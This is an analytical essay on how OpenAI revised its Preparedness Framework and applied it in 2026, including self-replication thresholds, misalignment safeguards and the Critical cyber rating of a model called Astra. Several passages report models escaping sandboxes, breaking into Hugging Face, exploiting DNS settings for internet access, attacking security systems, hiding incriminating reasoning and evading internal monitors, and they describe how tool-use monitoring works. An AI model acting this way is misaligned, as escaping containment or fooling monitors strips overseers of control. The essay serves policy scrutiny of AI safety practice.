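The other category is Undermining Safeguards. For instance, a model might collude with another model that is supposed to oversee it, or plant weaknesses in the code that runs the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, supports the Research Categories in general but warns that models might undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice.

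OpenAI's response to Long-range Autonomy would partly make up for the weak requirements that High self-improvement capability triggers. A model with that capability would need security controls and a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. But OpenAI calls this response only "potential", and it left decisions about deployment under Long-range Autonomy for later.

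In its May 2026 companion document, OpenAI recombined some of what it had separated in 2025. It set three tiers for loss of control, each of which combines autonomy with deception. A first-tier model can do complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily. A second-tier model works at about the level of an expert and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control.

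One of OpenAI's examples for the third tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to stop it, which comes close to self-replication. But a model of ordinary ability that copies itself between servers would not fit the tier, because it would not be better than the leading experts. OpenAI also describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

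### An automated research intern

In the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI rated the coding model below High in self-improvement, as it had rated o3 and o4-mini the year before.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company now has an automated research intern. OpenAI uses this term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, had already told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

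Whether the model reaches the High threshold depends on how much it helps OpenAI's researchers, and much of the evidence in the September post is relevant to that. The job title matters little, even though an intern sounds more junior than the mid-career engineer in the threshold.

Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. One team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems because agents had become so good at solving them.

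None of this directly shows how much faster the research is going. An agent may run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. OpenAI had also gained a lot of computing power since 2025, which by itself allows more experiments. Its figures on agents' success rates are more relevant, and those rates generally rose between January and July. But an AI system graded the tasks, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

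Human engineers also sometimes need a colleague to step in, so the interventions don't prove that the agents fall short of High. Based on these figures, OpenAI is probably close to the threshold and may have crossed it, but the company did not say in the post whether it has.

A High rating would require the same security controls as High cybersecurity, a level Astra had already passed. The main addition would be the report on misalignment safeguards, if OpenAI chose to apply its potential response for Long-range Autonomy.

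The Critical threshold is further off. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the agents write. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it says it does not yet know how to reach fully automated self-improvement safely. If the automated researcher outperformed human research scientists, it would meet the leading indicator for Critical. OpenAI would then have to halt development unless it had already worked out adequate safeguards.

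If the danger is the speed of research across the whole company, halting work on one model may also do little to reduce it. When OpenAI put extra security restrictions on Astra in August 2026, the computing power going to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own post at about the same time. He warned that faster progress was creating new dangers and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

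### How close models are to replicating themselves

The best public measurements of self-replication come from the UK AI Security Institute. RepliBench, a set of tests the institute published in April 2025, divides the ability into four parts: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of the system that holds them, copying the model onto new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. Models attempt tasks from each part in a controlled environment, so no test involves an actual escape.

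In the first round, models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute later reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. It cautioned that models were still unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions.

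The caution is reasonable, because a model has to complete every part to replicate. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Outside a test, a cloud company might also notice a suspicious customer, or the developer might notice someone copying its weights. But a developer runs many copies of a model at once, and only one of them has to succeed. The figures are for models from 2025, and OpenAI's agents have become better at long tasks since then.

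OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during tests in 2026, the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model would probably have to break out of isolation in order to escape with its own weights, though the two are not the same.

### Does the reason for the demotion still hold?

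OpenAI's 2025 argument about threat models still has some force. A model that pays for its own servers by doing freelance work harms nobody just by existing. Severe harm requires a further act, such as an attack on a power grid, and OpenAI already tracks the capabilities a model would need for most attacks of that kind. On this view, self-replication makes other dangers worse but is not a separate danger, and OpenAI can monitor it as a Research Category.

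But a model that speeds up AI research would also lead to severe harm only indirectly. OpenAI's stated worry is that new capabilities and risks would emerge faster than it could identify and mitigate them. It nevertheless gave self-improvement two thresholds. If an indirect path to severe harm is enough for self-improvement, OpenAI needs a further reason why it is not enough for self-replication.

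One of OpenAI's five conditions for tracking a risk is that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, and self-replication may meet it better than self-improvement does. A company can stop an automated research programme by switching off its own computers, but it cannot switch off copies of a model running on servers it does not know about. OpenAI itself made this argument for the Critical level in 2023.

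Difficulty of measurement is now a weaker excuse for having no self-replication threshold. The UK institute's tests break self-replication into tasks that a developer can run before a release, much as OpenAI sketched in 2023. The tests do not track severe harm perfectly, but neither do OpenAI's tests for self-improvement, since nobody knows how many agent-hours equal a mid-career engineer. The institute's doubts about real conditions give reason to think that models have not yet reached a dangerous level, but they do not justify having no threshold, because a threshold is only useful if a developer sets it before a model reaches that level.

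There is also an argument for waiting, since a badly chosen threshold could stop work on a harmless model that is good at renting servers, a normal part of a software engineer's job. OpenAI could avoid this by setting the High threshold at completing the whole chain in a realistic test, with identity checks and defenders who try to shut the model down. It could then require safeguards against misalignment from that point on. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework in 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023. The rewrite would be an obvious occasion to restore a self-replication threshold.

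## How OpenAI rewrote its nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber thresholds

OpenAI's other two categories in 2023 were cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2025 it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the second category and rewrote the thresholds for everything that remained. Models now reach the cyber thresholds more easily, and the biological and chemical ones less easily. When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI no longer promises to bring its score down to a fixed level before release, and instead judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

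### Nuclear and radiological weapons

In 2023 OpenAI applied the same thresholds to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would have been rated High if it enabled someone with basic training to create either a nuclear or a biological threat. But OpenAI was already more worried about biological and chemical weapons, because the materials for them are easier to obtain.

OpenAI gave two reasons for demoting nuclear and radiological weapons to a Research Category. One was that bomb-makers face physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction). The other was that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk. It said it would keep building safeguards against high-risk questions about weapons and testing whether its models refuse them. If its research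 found a dangerous capability, it said it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. This plan is more useful than its plan for self-replication, which is only to change the framework, but OpenAI set no threshold for when the weapons plan would apply.

Both reasons are about nuclear weapons. A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives and needs neither fissile material nor a secret design. OpenAI gave no separate reason for demoting radiological risks, and said only that nuclear risks are probably much more severe and that it will prioritise them in its research. A dirty bomb would be unlikely to kill thousands of people, but it could cause extremely expensive contamination in a city centre.

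Mowshowitz accepted the demotion because he considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four threats. That seems fair for current models, but in version 2 OpenAI promises to publish capability evaluations only for Tracked Categories, so outsiders may not notice if a later model comes closer to being dangerous. OpenAI's companion document of May 2026 lists nuclear attacks among the risks it covers, but the two upper tiers for weapons mention only biological and chemical threats.

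### The biological and chemical thresholds

The table compares the thresholds in the two versions. A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking software through a flaw its maker does not yet know about.

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Reaching it is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, High | An expert can develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training can create a threat | A novice with a basic technical background can create a known biological or chemical threat | Harder |
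| Weapons, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, anyone at all can create a known threat, or the model can complete the whole production process itself | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model can complete the whole production process for a biological threat | Harder |
| Cyber, High | Without human help, the model can develop high-value exploits against hardened targets, or carry out an operation from a detailed strategy | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Probably easier |
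| Cyber, Critical | The model can develop zero-day exploits of every severity across all software projects, or devise and carry out a novel attack from a high-level goal | The model can develop such exploits in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out a novel attack from a high-level goal | Easier |

The main change to the High level for weapons is that a model no longer reaches it by helping experts. OpenAI had a good reason to include experts in 2023. A model's ability to help an expert create a weak new threat is an early sign that models may soon help create catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences may not exist.

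In 2025 OpenAI gave High and Critical new general definitions. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability opens up a new one. The Critical threshold covers new pathogens only if they are highly dangerous, comparable to those the US Centers for Disease Control puts in its most serious class, such as smallpox. A model that helps an expert make a milder new pathogen now falls between the two levels, although the general definition of Critical would seem to include it. OpenAI did not explain this gap.

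OpenAI also removed two cases from the Critical level. A model that enables anyone to create a known threat is now High. A model that can run the whole production of a nerve agent by itself is no longer Critical either, because OpenAI limited that part of the threshold to biology. It would probably still be High, since it would greatly help novices. But OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for chemical weapons too, so a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology might be rated too low.

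OpenAI also made the High threshold easier to reach by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021, whereas in 2023 it gave no date. Suppose 5 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous procedure with 2021 tools, 30 can with last year's chatbot, and 35 can with a new model. The new model helps 5 more novices than last year's chatbot, but 30 more than the 2021 tools. The fixed date prevents OpenAI from discounting a danger because earlier AI models have already made it common.

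Mowshowitz wrote that the biological and chemical thresholds had become stronger and made more sense. He is right that they are clearer, but apart from the 2021 baseline, the changes mostly loosen them. The new High level is still open to interpretation, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them.

### The cyber thresholds

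OpenAI changed its cyber threshold from breaking into all software projects to breaking into many hardened critical systems. No model was ever likely to meet the old condition, and no tester could have confirmed that one had. Astra met the new one in 2026. OpenAI only partly updated the explanation beside the threshold, which still refers to exploits "for all software".

The High level is harder to compare. In the 2025 version, targets need to be only "reasonably" hardened, and flaws must be relevant to an attacker's operations but need not be of high value, so more models should qualify. But a model must now exploit the flaws, whereas in 2023 it only had to produce a proof of concept, which demonstrates that an attacker could exploit them. OpenAI also did not say how much a model has to do to remove a bottleneck.

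Mowshowitz considered the cyber thresholds essentially unchanged. OpenAI did keep its 2023 wording on the ability to carry out a novel attack from a high-level goal, but it no longer refers to all software projects, which is a substantial change.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to the word "automating" in the High threshold, because a model could make human hackers far more productive before it automated their work. In 2023 OpenAI rated this kind of help Medium, with more than 2x time saved on key tasks as an example. A Medium score did not block a release, so removing the Medium level removed a warning without lifting any restriction.

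### From a target score to a judgement

Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would score a model with and without its safeguards. If the model scored High without them, OpenAI could release it only once the safeguards lowered the score to Medium. OpenAI suggested that limiting access to trusted users might be enough to do this.

Under version 2, OpenAI tests the model without its usual refusals and gives no second score. If the model reaches High, staff prepare a Safeguards Report that sets out the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work and how much risk is left. The Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

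OpenAI could already have released a model with High capability in 2023 if its safeguards were good enough, although Goldman and Kahn reported the change as a new willingness to release high-risk models. Mowshowitz called the revision a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments, but also said it was not a functional change, because both versions rely on safeguards to handle High risk.

The new method of checking safeguards is better than the old one. Under the old method, a safeguarded model that refused all 100 questions in a biology test would get a low score, even if a user could get the answers by rewording the questions. OpenAI called this approach flawed, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same criticism. OpenAI now proposes to examine each safeguard separately, for instance by counting how many accounts testers can create without detection or timing how long it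 takes to fix a known way around the refusals.

But OpenAI also gave up a defined target in Version 2. In 2023, a model with a Medium score for weapons could help existing experts create a known threat but could not help people with basic training create one. An outside tester could at least try to check that. Version 2 doesn't specify how much risk may remain after OpenAI has sufficiently minimised it.

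OpenAI's explanation that the Low and Medium levels had played no operational role is only partly convincing, because Medium, though it set off no safeguards of its own, was the highest score at which OpenAI could release a model. Mowshowitz regretted losing a scale that let people follow a model's progress towards High. OpenAI brought back something similar in May 2026 by adding a lower tier for cyber and weapons risks to its companion document. For weapons, this tier includes models that give experts a little help.

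The rules for Critical models changed similarly. In 2023, OpenAI aimed to bring such models down to High. Version 2 instead refers to a Critical standard of safeguards and security controls, which OpenAI had not yet specified. The company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026, it treated the model as High in both biology and cybersecurity and applied the corresponding safeguards. This was OpenAI's first launch at High for cybersecurity, and it chose that designation without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

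### One model under both versions

Suppose OpenAI has a model that can help an expert devise a new biological threat, though not a highly dangerous one. It gives novices no useful help. It is as persuasive as a campaigner who can sway a whole country, but unremarkable at hacking and AI research.

Under the 2023 version, this model scores High for weapons because it enables an expert to develop a novel threat, and High for persuasion because it matches a country-wide change agent. OpenAI would have to tighten its security against theft of the model and could not release it until safeguards had lowered both scores to Medium. Development could continue in the meantime, because only a Critical score would stop it. Once released, the model could at most help experts with known threats and write as persuasively as a typical newspaper columnist.

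One of OpenAI's two example scenarios in 2023 involved a model that scored High for persuasion. OpenAI expected that foreign disinformation groups might try to steal the model, and it wanted a qualified outside auditor, if it could find one, to confirm the lower score before release.

Under version 2, the same model crosses no threshold. It does not reach High in biology because it doesn't help novices, or Critical because the new threat is not dangerous enough. Persuasion is no longer a category. OpenAI would still run its biological tests and publish the results, and the Safety Advisory Group could ask for a closer study. OpenAI might also choose to add safeguards, but the framework would not require them or any extra security, and OpenAI could release the model to everyone at once.

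OpenAI both dropped persuasion and changed the 2023 weapons threshold, and this result depends on both changes. If it had only dropped persuasion, the model would still have been rated High in one category, and OpenAI would still have had to bring that score down.

The gap in the weapons thresholds may not be very wide. If the model also helped novices create known threats, it would be High under both versions, and if the new pathogen were as dangerous as smallpox, it would be Critical under both. A general chatbot that can guide an expert to a new threat can probably also help a novice create a known one. A specialised protein-design model might be different, because only an expert would know how to use its results.

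### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor, a possibility the 2023 version did not mention. The clause applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category without comparable safeguards. After rigorously confirming this, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that category if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

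A reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can already get help with a known pathogen from an unprotected model, strict refusals by OpenAI would prevent little harm and would still hinder legitimate biologists.

Goldman and Kahn quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said the race to the bottom was speeding up, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who said competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. They also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. That overstates the clause, which lets OpenAI adjust the level of its safeguards but doesn't exempt a Critical model from having them.

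*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* defends the clause, arguing that it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. But it doesn't express trust that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival. Mowshowitz liked the duty to make a public announcement, but wanted OpenAI to name the other company as well. He also wanted firmer wording so that two companies could not each accuse the other of acting recklessly first.

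OpenAI can easily stay more protective than a rival that has no safeguards, so the important condition is the one about overall risk. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. The Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models in its ordinary reviews of whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's carelessness could therefore influence a release without OpenAI using the clause or announcing anything.

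### Fine-tuned models and outside testers

Someone who fine-tuned a model, by training the finished model further on narrower material such as virology papers, might get more dangerous help from it than they could through clever questions. In 2023 OpenAI therefore promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI mentions such testing only as an example of what it might do before releasing a model's weights, but it still promises to test a version that rarely refuses requests.

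A footnote in version 2 covers new models that OpenAI makes from existing ones, for example by fine-tuning a model, using it to train a smaller one, or storing its weights less precisely to save computing power. OpenAI says that if the original model was below the High threshold, the new one will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly.

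Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Goldman and Kahn. He called this a quiet reduction in its commitments, though he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* claims that OpenAI had ignored its 2023 promise to run these tests. If so, the revision changed little in practice, but it removed a promise that outsiders could have held OpenAI to.

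The footnote makes sense when OpenAI has only reduced the precision of a model's weights, since this is unlikely to make the model more capable. Applying it is riskier when a model was fine-tuned from one just below High. A small improvement could take the new model over the threshold, and without new tests OpenAI might have no reason to suspect it.

OpenAI also weakened its promises about outside testers. In 2023 it said qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards, and that it would keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. Under version 2, it works with third parties on capability tests if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and if such work is "available and feasible". It attaches similar conditions to outside tests of its safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new wording weaker but more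 honest, saying that OpenAI had also ignored the promise of audits.

### Safeguards against a misaligned model

In version 2, OpenAI added an important requirement for misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. Such a model might be able to break through OpenAI's own monitoring, which the company relies on to control every other risk. In 2023, OpenAI asked for evidence of alignment only at the Critical level and did not say how to obtain it.

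OpenAI lists five kinds of argument that could show a model is safe enough:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself.
- It consistently applies human values, even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
- People or other AI systems would notice and stop harmful actions.
- The model lacks the access it would need to do harm.

One of these arguments may be enough, provided that OpenAI has dealt with every plausible route to severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises concerns about the arguments from values and from instructions, since OpenAI would support them largely by watching how models behave. A scheming model could behave well in nearly every case and do something catastrophic only rarely, so testers might never see it. The arguments from monitoring and limited access are more promising because they don't depend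 on the model's good intentions. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI acknowledges misalignment risks in several categories but requires these safeguards in only one.

The requirement soon led to a dispute even in that category. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the group's interpretation but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". In its list of safeguards, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for High cyber capability without further conditions. But the risk description beside it refers to models bypassing OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" Long-range Autonomy, which is only a Research Category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described the same ambiguity in 2025.

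Experts raised doubts about these safeguards again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Fortune (2026). By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which models use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This goes further than version 2, where the monitoring requirement depends on a High cyber rating and large-scale use.

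### Does version 2 guarantee any mitigation?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, divides the MIT repository's 24 kinds of risk into three groups. OpenAI asks for some evaluation of three kinds and some research into another three. It allows but does not ask for evaluation of the other 18, which include privacy, disinformation, fraud and environmental harm.

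These numbers depend heavily on how the repository divides risks. Cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons all fall under one heading, while AI self-improvement contributes to two. Unequal performance across groups and AI welfare each count as much as weapons that could kill thousands. OpenAI never meant its framework to cover every harm from AI, so a low count doesn't show that it has neglected catastrophic risks. The gaps for disinformation and fraud are more significant, because OpenAI's old persuasion category partly covered both.

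Coggins and colleagues also sort OpenAI's commitments by strength. In their terms, a document "demands" something only if nobody can work around it, and otherwise "requests" it. They find that version 2 demands no evaluation of any risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides on its resources, and can reject its advice or make decisions without it. A committee of the board can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. They question the committee's independence because Altman co-led it, but their source for his role is OpenAI's 2024 announcement that it was forming the committee.

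The claim that version 2 guarantees no mitigation is correct under this strict definition. But hardly any voluntary company policy would meet the definition, and the 2023 version would not either. Like version 2, it let OpenAI's leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group, in almost the same words. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the 2025 revision weakened the framework.

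The same problem affects its finding that version 2 encourages OpenAI to release models with Medium capabilities. OpenAI had explicitly allowed such releases in 2023, and removing the "Medium" label did not make them easier.

A commitment can also influence a company without guaranteeing how it will act. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex even though it was unsure whether the model had reached the cyber threshold. The dispute over misalignment safeguards for the same model supports the argument of Coggins and colleagues, since OpenAI interpreted its own ambiguous requirement. Their study did not consider one reason for OpenAI to keep its promises. California now forbids developers to make misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

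## The first OpenAI model to reach a Critical threshold

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It first had to apply this rule in August 2026, to an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI stopped part of the work on Astra, rated it Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, and released a restricted version two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Development never stopped completely, and OpenAI described the new safeguards in posts and a system card without adding them to the framework. OpenAI can argue that it complied, but only because the rule was loosely worded.

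### The Hugging Face incident

A security incident that did not involve Astra had already disrupted OpenAI's research in July. During a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software, the agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. After testing this retrospectively, OpenAI said it believed that the safeguards on its released models at the time would have prevented the incident. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed to the company underestimating what it could do. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with a new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's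 *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

### Which work stopped and which continued

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access.

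OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks, and it gave two slightly different explanations. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI presented the pause as part of its response to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. On 1 September, it linked the pause only to the incident. The second explanation makes the pause weaker evidence that OpenAI was following its rule on Critical models, since the company would have had reason to stop training after a break-in regardless of what Astra could do.

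The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The table shows what happened to this and other work.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools | Paused it right after the Hugging Face incident, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume |
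| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra | Paused it for two weeks |
| Astra activities that fell short of the new security requirements | Paused them from 7 August until they complied; a significant number were still on hold on 18 August |
| Astra activities that met the requirements | Let them continue |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Held it back until 28 August |
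| Some smaller experimental training runs | Was still holding them back on 1 September |

On 18 August OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had been very costly and had delayed its frontier research. But some Astra training continued throughout August, and OpenAI restarted the largest run four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. All were in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

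Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Its browser attack ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

To reach the Critical threshold in this way, a model must be able to break into "many" hardened critical systems without human help. The examples OpenAI published on 1 September cover only a few, but it had also used private tests, so outsiders have to take "many" partly on trust. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution, because the higher rating brought stricter requirements.

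### The safeguards OpenAI specified

OpenAI said that the safeguards on a model with Astra's cyber capability must robustly prevent malicious users from developing new exploits for critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own, both during development and after release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists several safeguards for using the model inside the company: encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of the model, monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and alignment tests that a version must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI also restricted staff access at first.

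The monitoring begins with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, roughly a word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If one of these systems finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

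The version released on 3 September could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got access to the advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to offer to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

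In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

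The monitoring can also be evaded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to commit sabotage without being noticed, it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI still considered the model safe to release because it was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. The case for release therefore depends more on Astra's good behaviour, which is harder to verify if its reasoning reveals less.

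### Is this a Critical standard?

OpenAI clearly specified safeguards, but it is less clear whether it specified a standard for them. Under version 2, staff choose how to measure each safeguard and set the result it has to achieve. In its 1 September post, OpenAI gave Astra's refusal rate as 91.5% but didn't give the rate it had required, so readers can't tell whether 85% would also have been enough. Other safeguards might stop most of the remaining 8.5%, but OpenAI gave no figure for how often all the safeguards together would fail.

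Many of the August measures are also similar to those OpenAI had already listed for High models in 2025, such as isolating workloads, encrypting data, limiting internet access and having one AI system supervise another. OpenAI has made them stricter and applied them more widely. For instance, it now monitors all use of Astra with tools, whereas before July it concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. But it did not say which improvements are needed because a model is Critical and which are needed only because the old High safeguards had proved too weak.

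The appendix to version 2 of OpenAI's framework gives examples of safeguards only for High models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it rated Astra Critical without doing so. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had not promised to make the update.

The post about Astra describes how OpenAI protected that model but does not commit the company to protecting the next one in the same way. OpenAI could later extend the time its staff have to investigate an alarm from 30 minutes to two hours without having to revise the framework or list the change in a change log.

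### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI's best argument is that it promised to halt development only until it had specified adequate safeguards. By 1 September it had described them, restarted its largest training run under new requirements, and concluded that the remaining risk was low enough for release. If that promise took effect when OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the company had already met the condition for lifting the halt.

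OpenAI also tightened security and accepted delays before it was certain that Astra had Critical capability. On 7 August it knew only that it could not rule this out. Its partial pause arguably served the purpose of the rule, since it stopped the activities that lacked enough protection. Stopping the safety tests run in a secure environment would have made it harder to find out how dangerous Astra was.

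The opposing argument is strongest for the three weeks before the rating. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, so it was still specifying them while some Astra training continued. In version 2, OpenAI also called for extra safeguards as soon as it forecasts that a model will reach Critical, though it did not expressly call for a halt at that point. A company that takes the threshold seriously could be expected to stop training first and then work out which parts were safe to resume. The phrase "halt further development" also does not naturally mean pausing only the activities that fail a security check.

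OpenAI probably stayed within the wording of the rule, but it did not do what most readers of the rule would have expected. The rule does not define development, set minimum content for a Critical standard or require OpenAI to publish one. OpenAI also decided for itself when Astra had reached the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough.

Later in September, OpenAI imposed a halt much closer to the one in the framework, but for a different reason. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in the DNS settings and gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company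 was evidently able to stop almost all such work when it wanted to, and it did so after a model actually escaped, whereas it had stopped only part of the work on its first Critical model.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

While OpenAI was assessing Astra, a dispute arose over whether it still had a team for this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI divided these responsibilities among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity. The company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

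OpenAI disputed the Financial Times report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's response.

The two accounts largely agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had an overview of all the risks, whereas OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has that overview.

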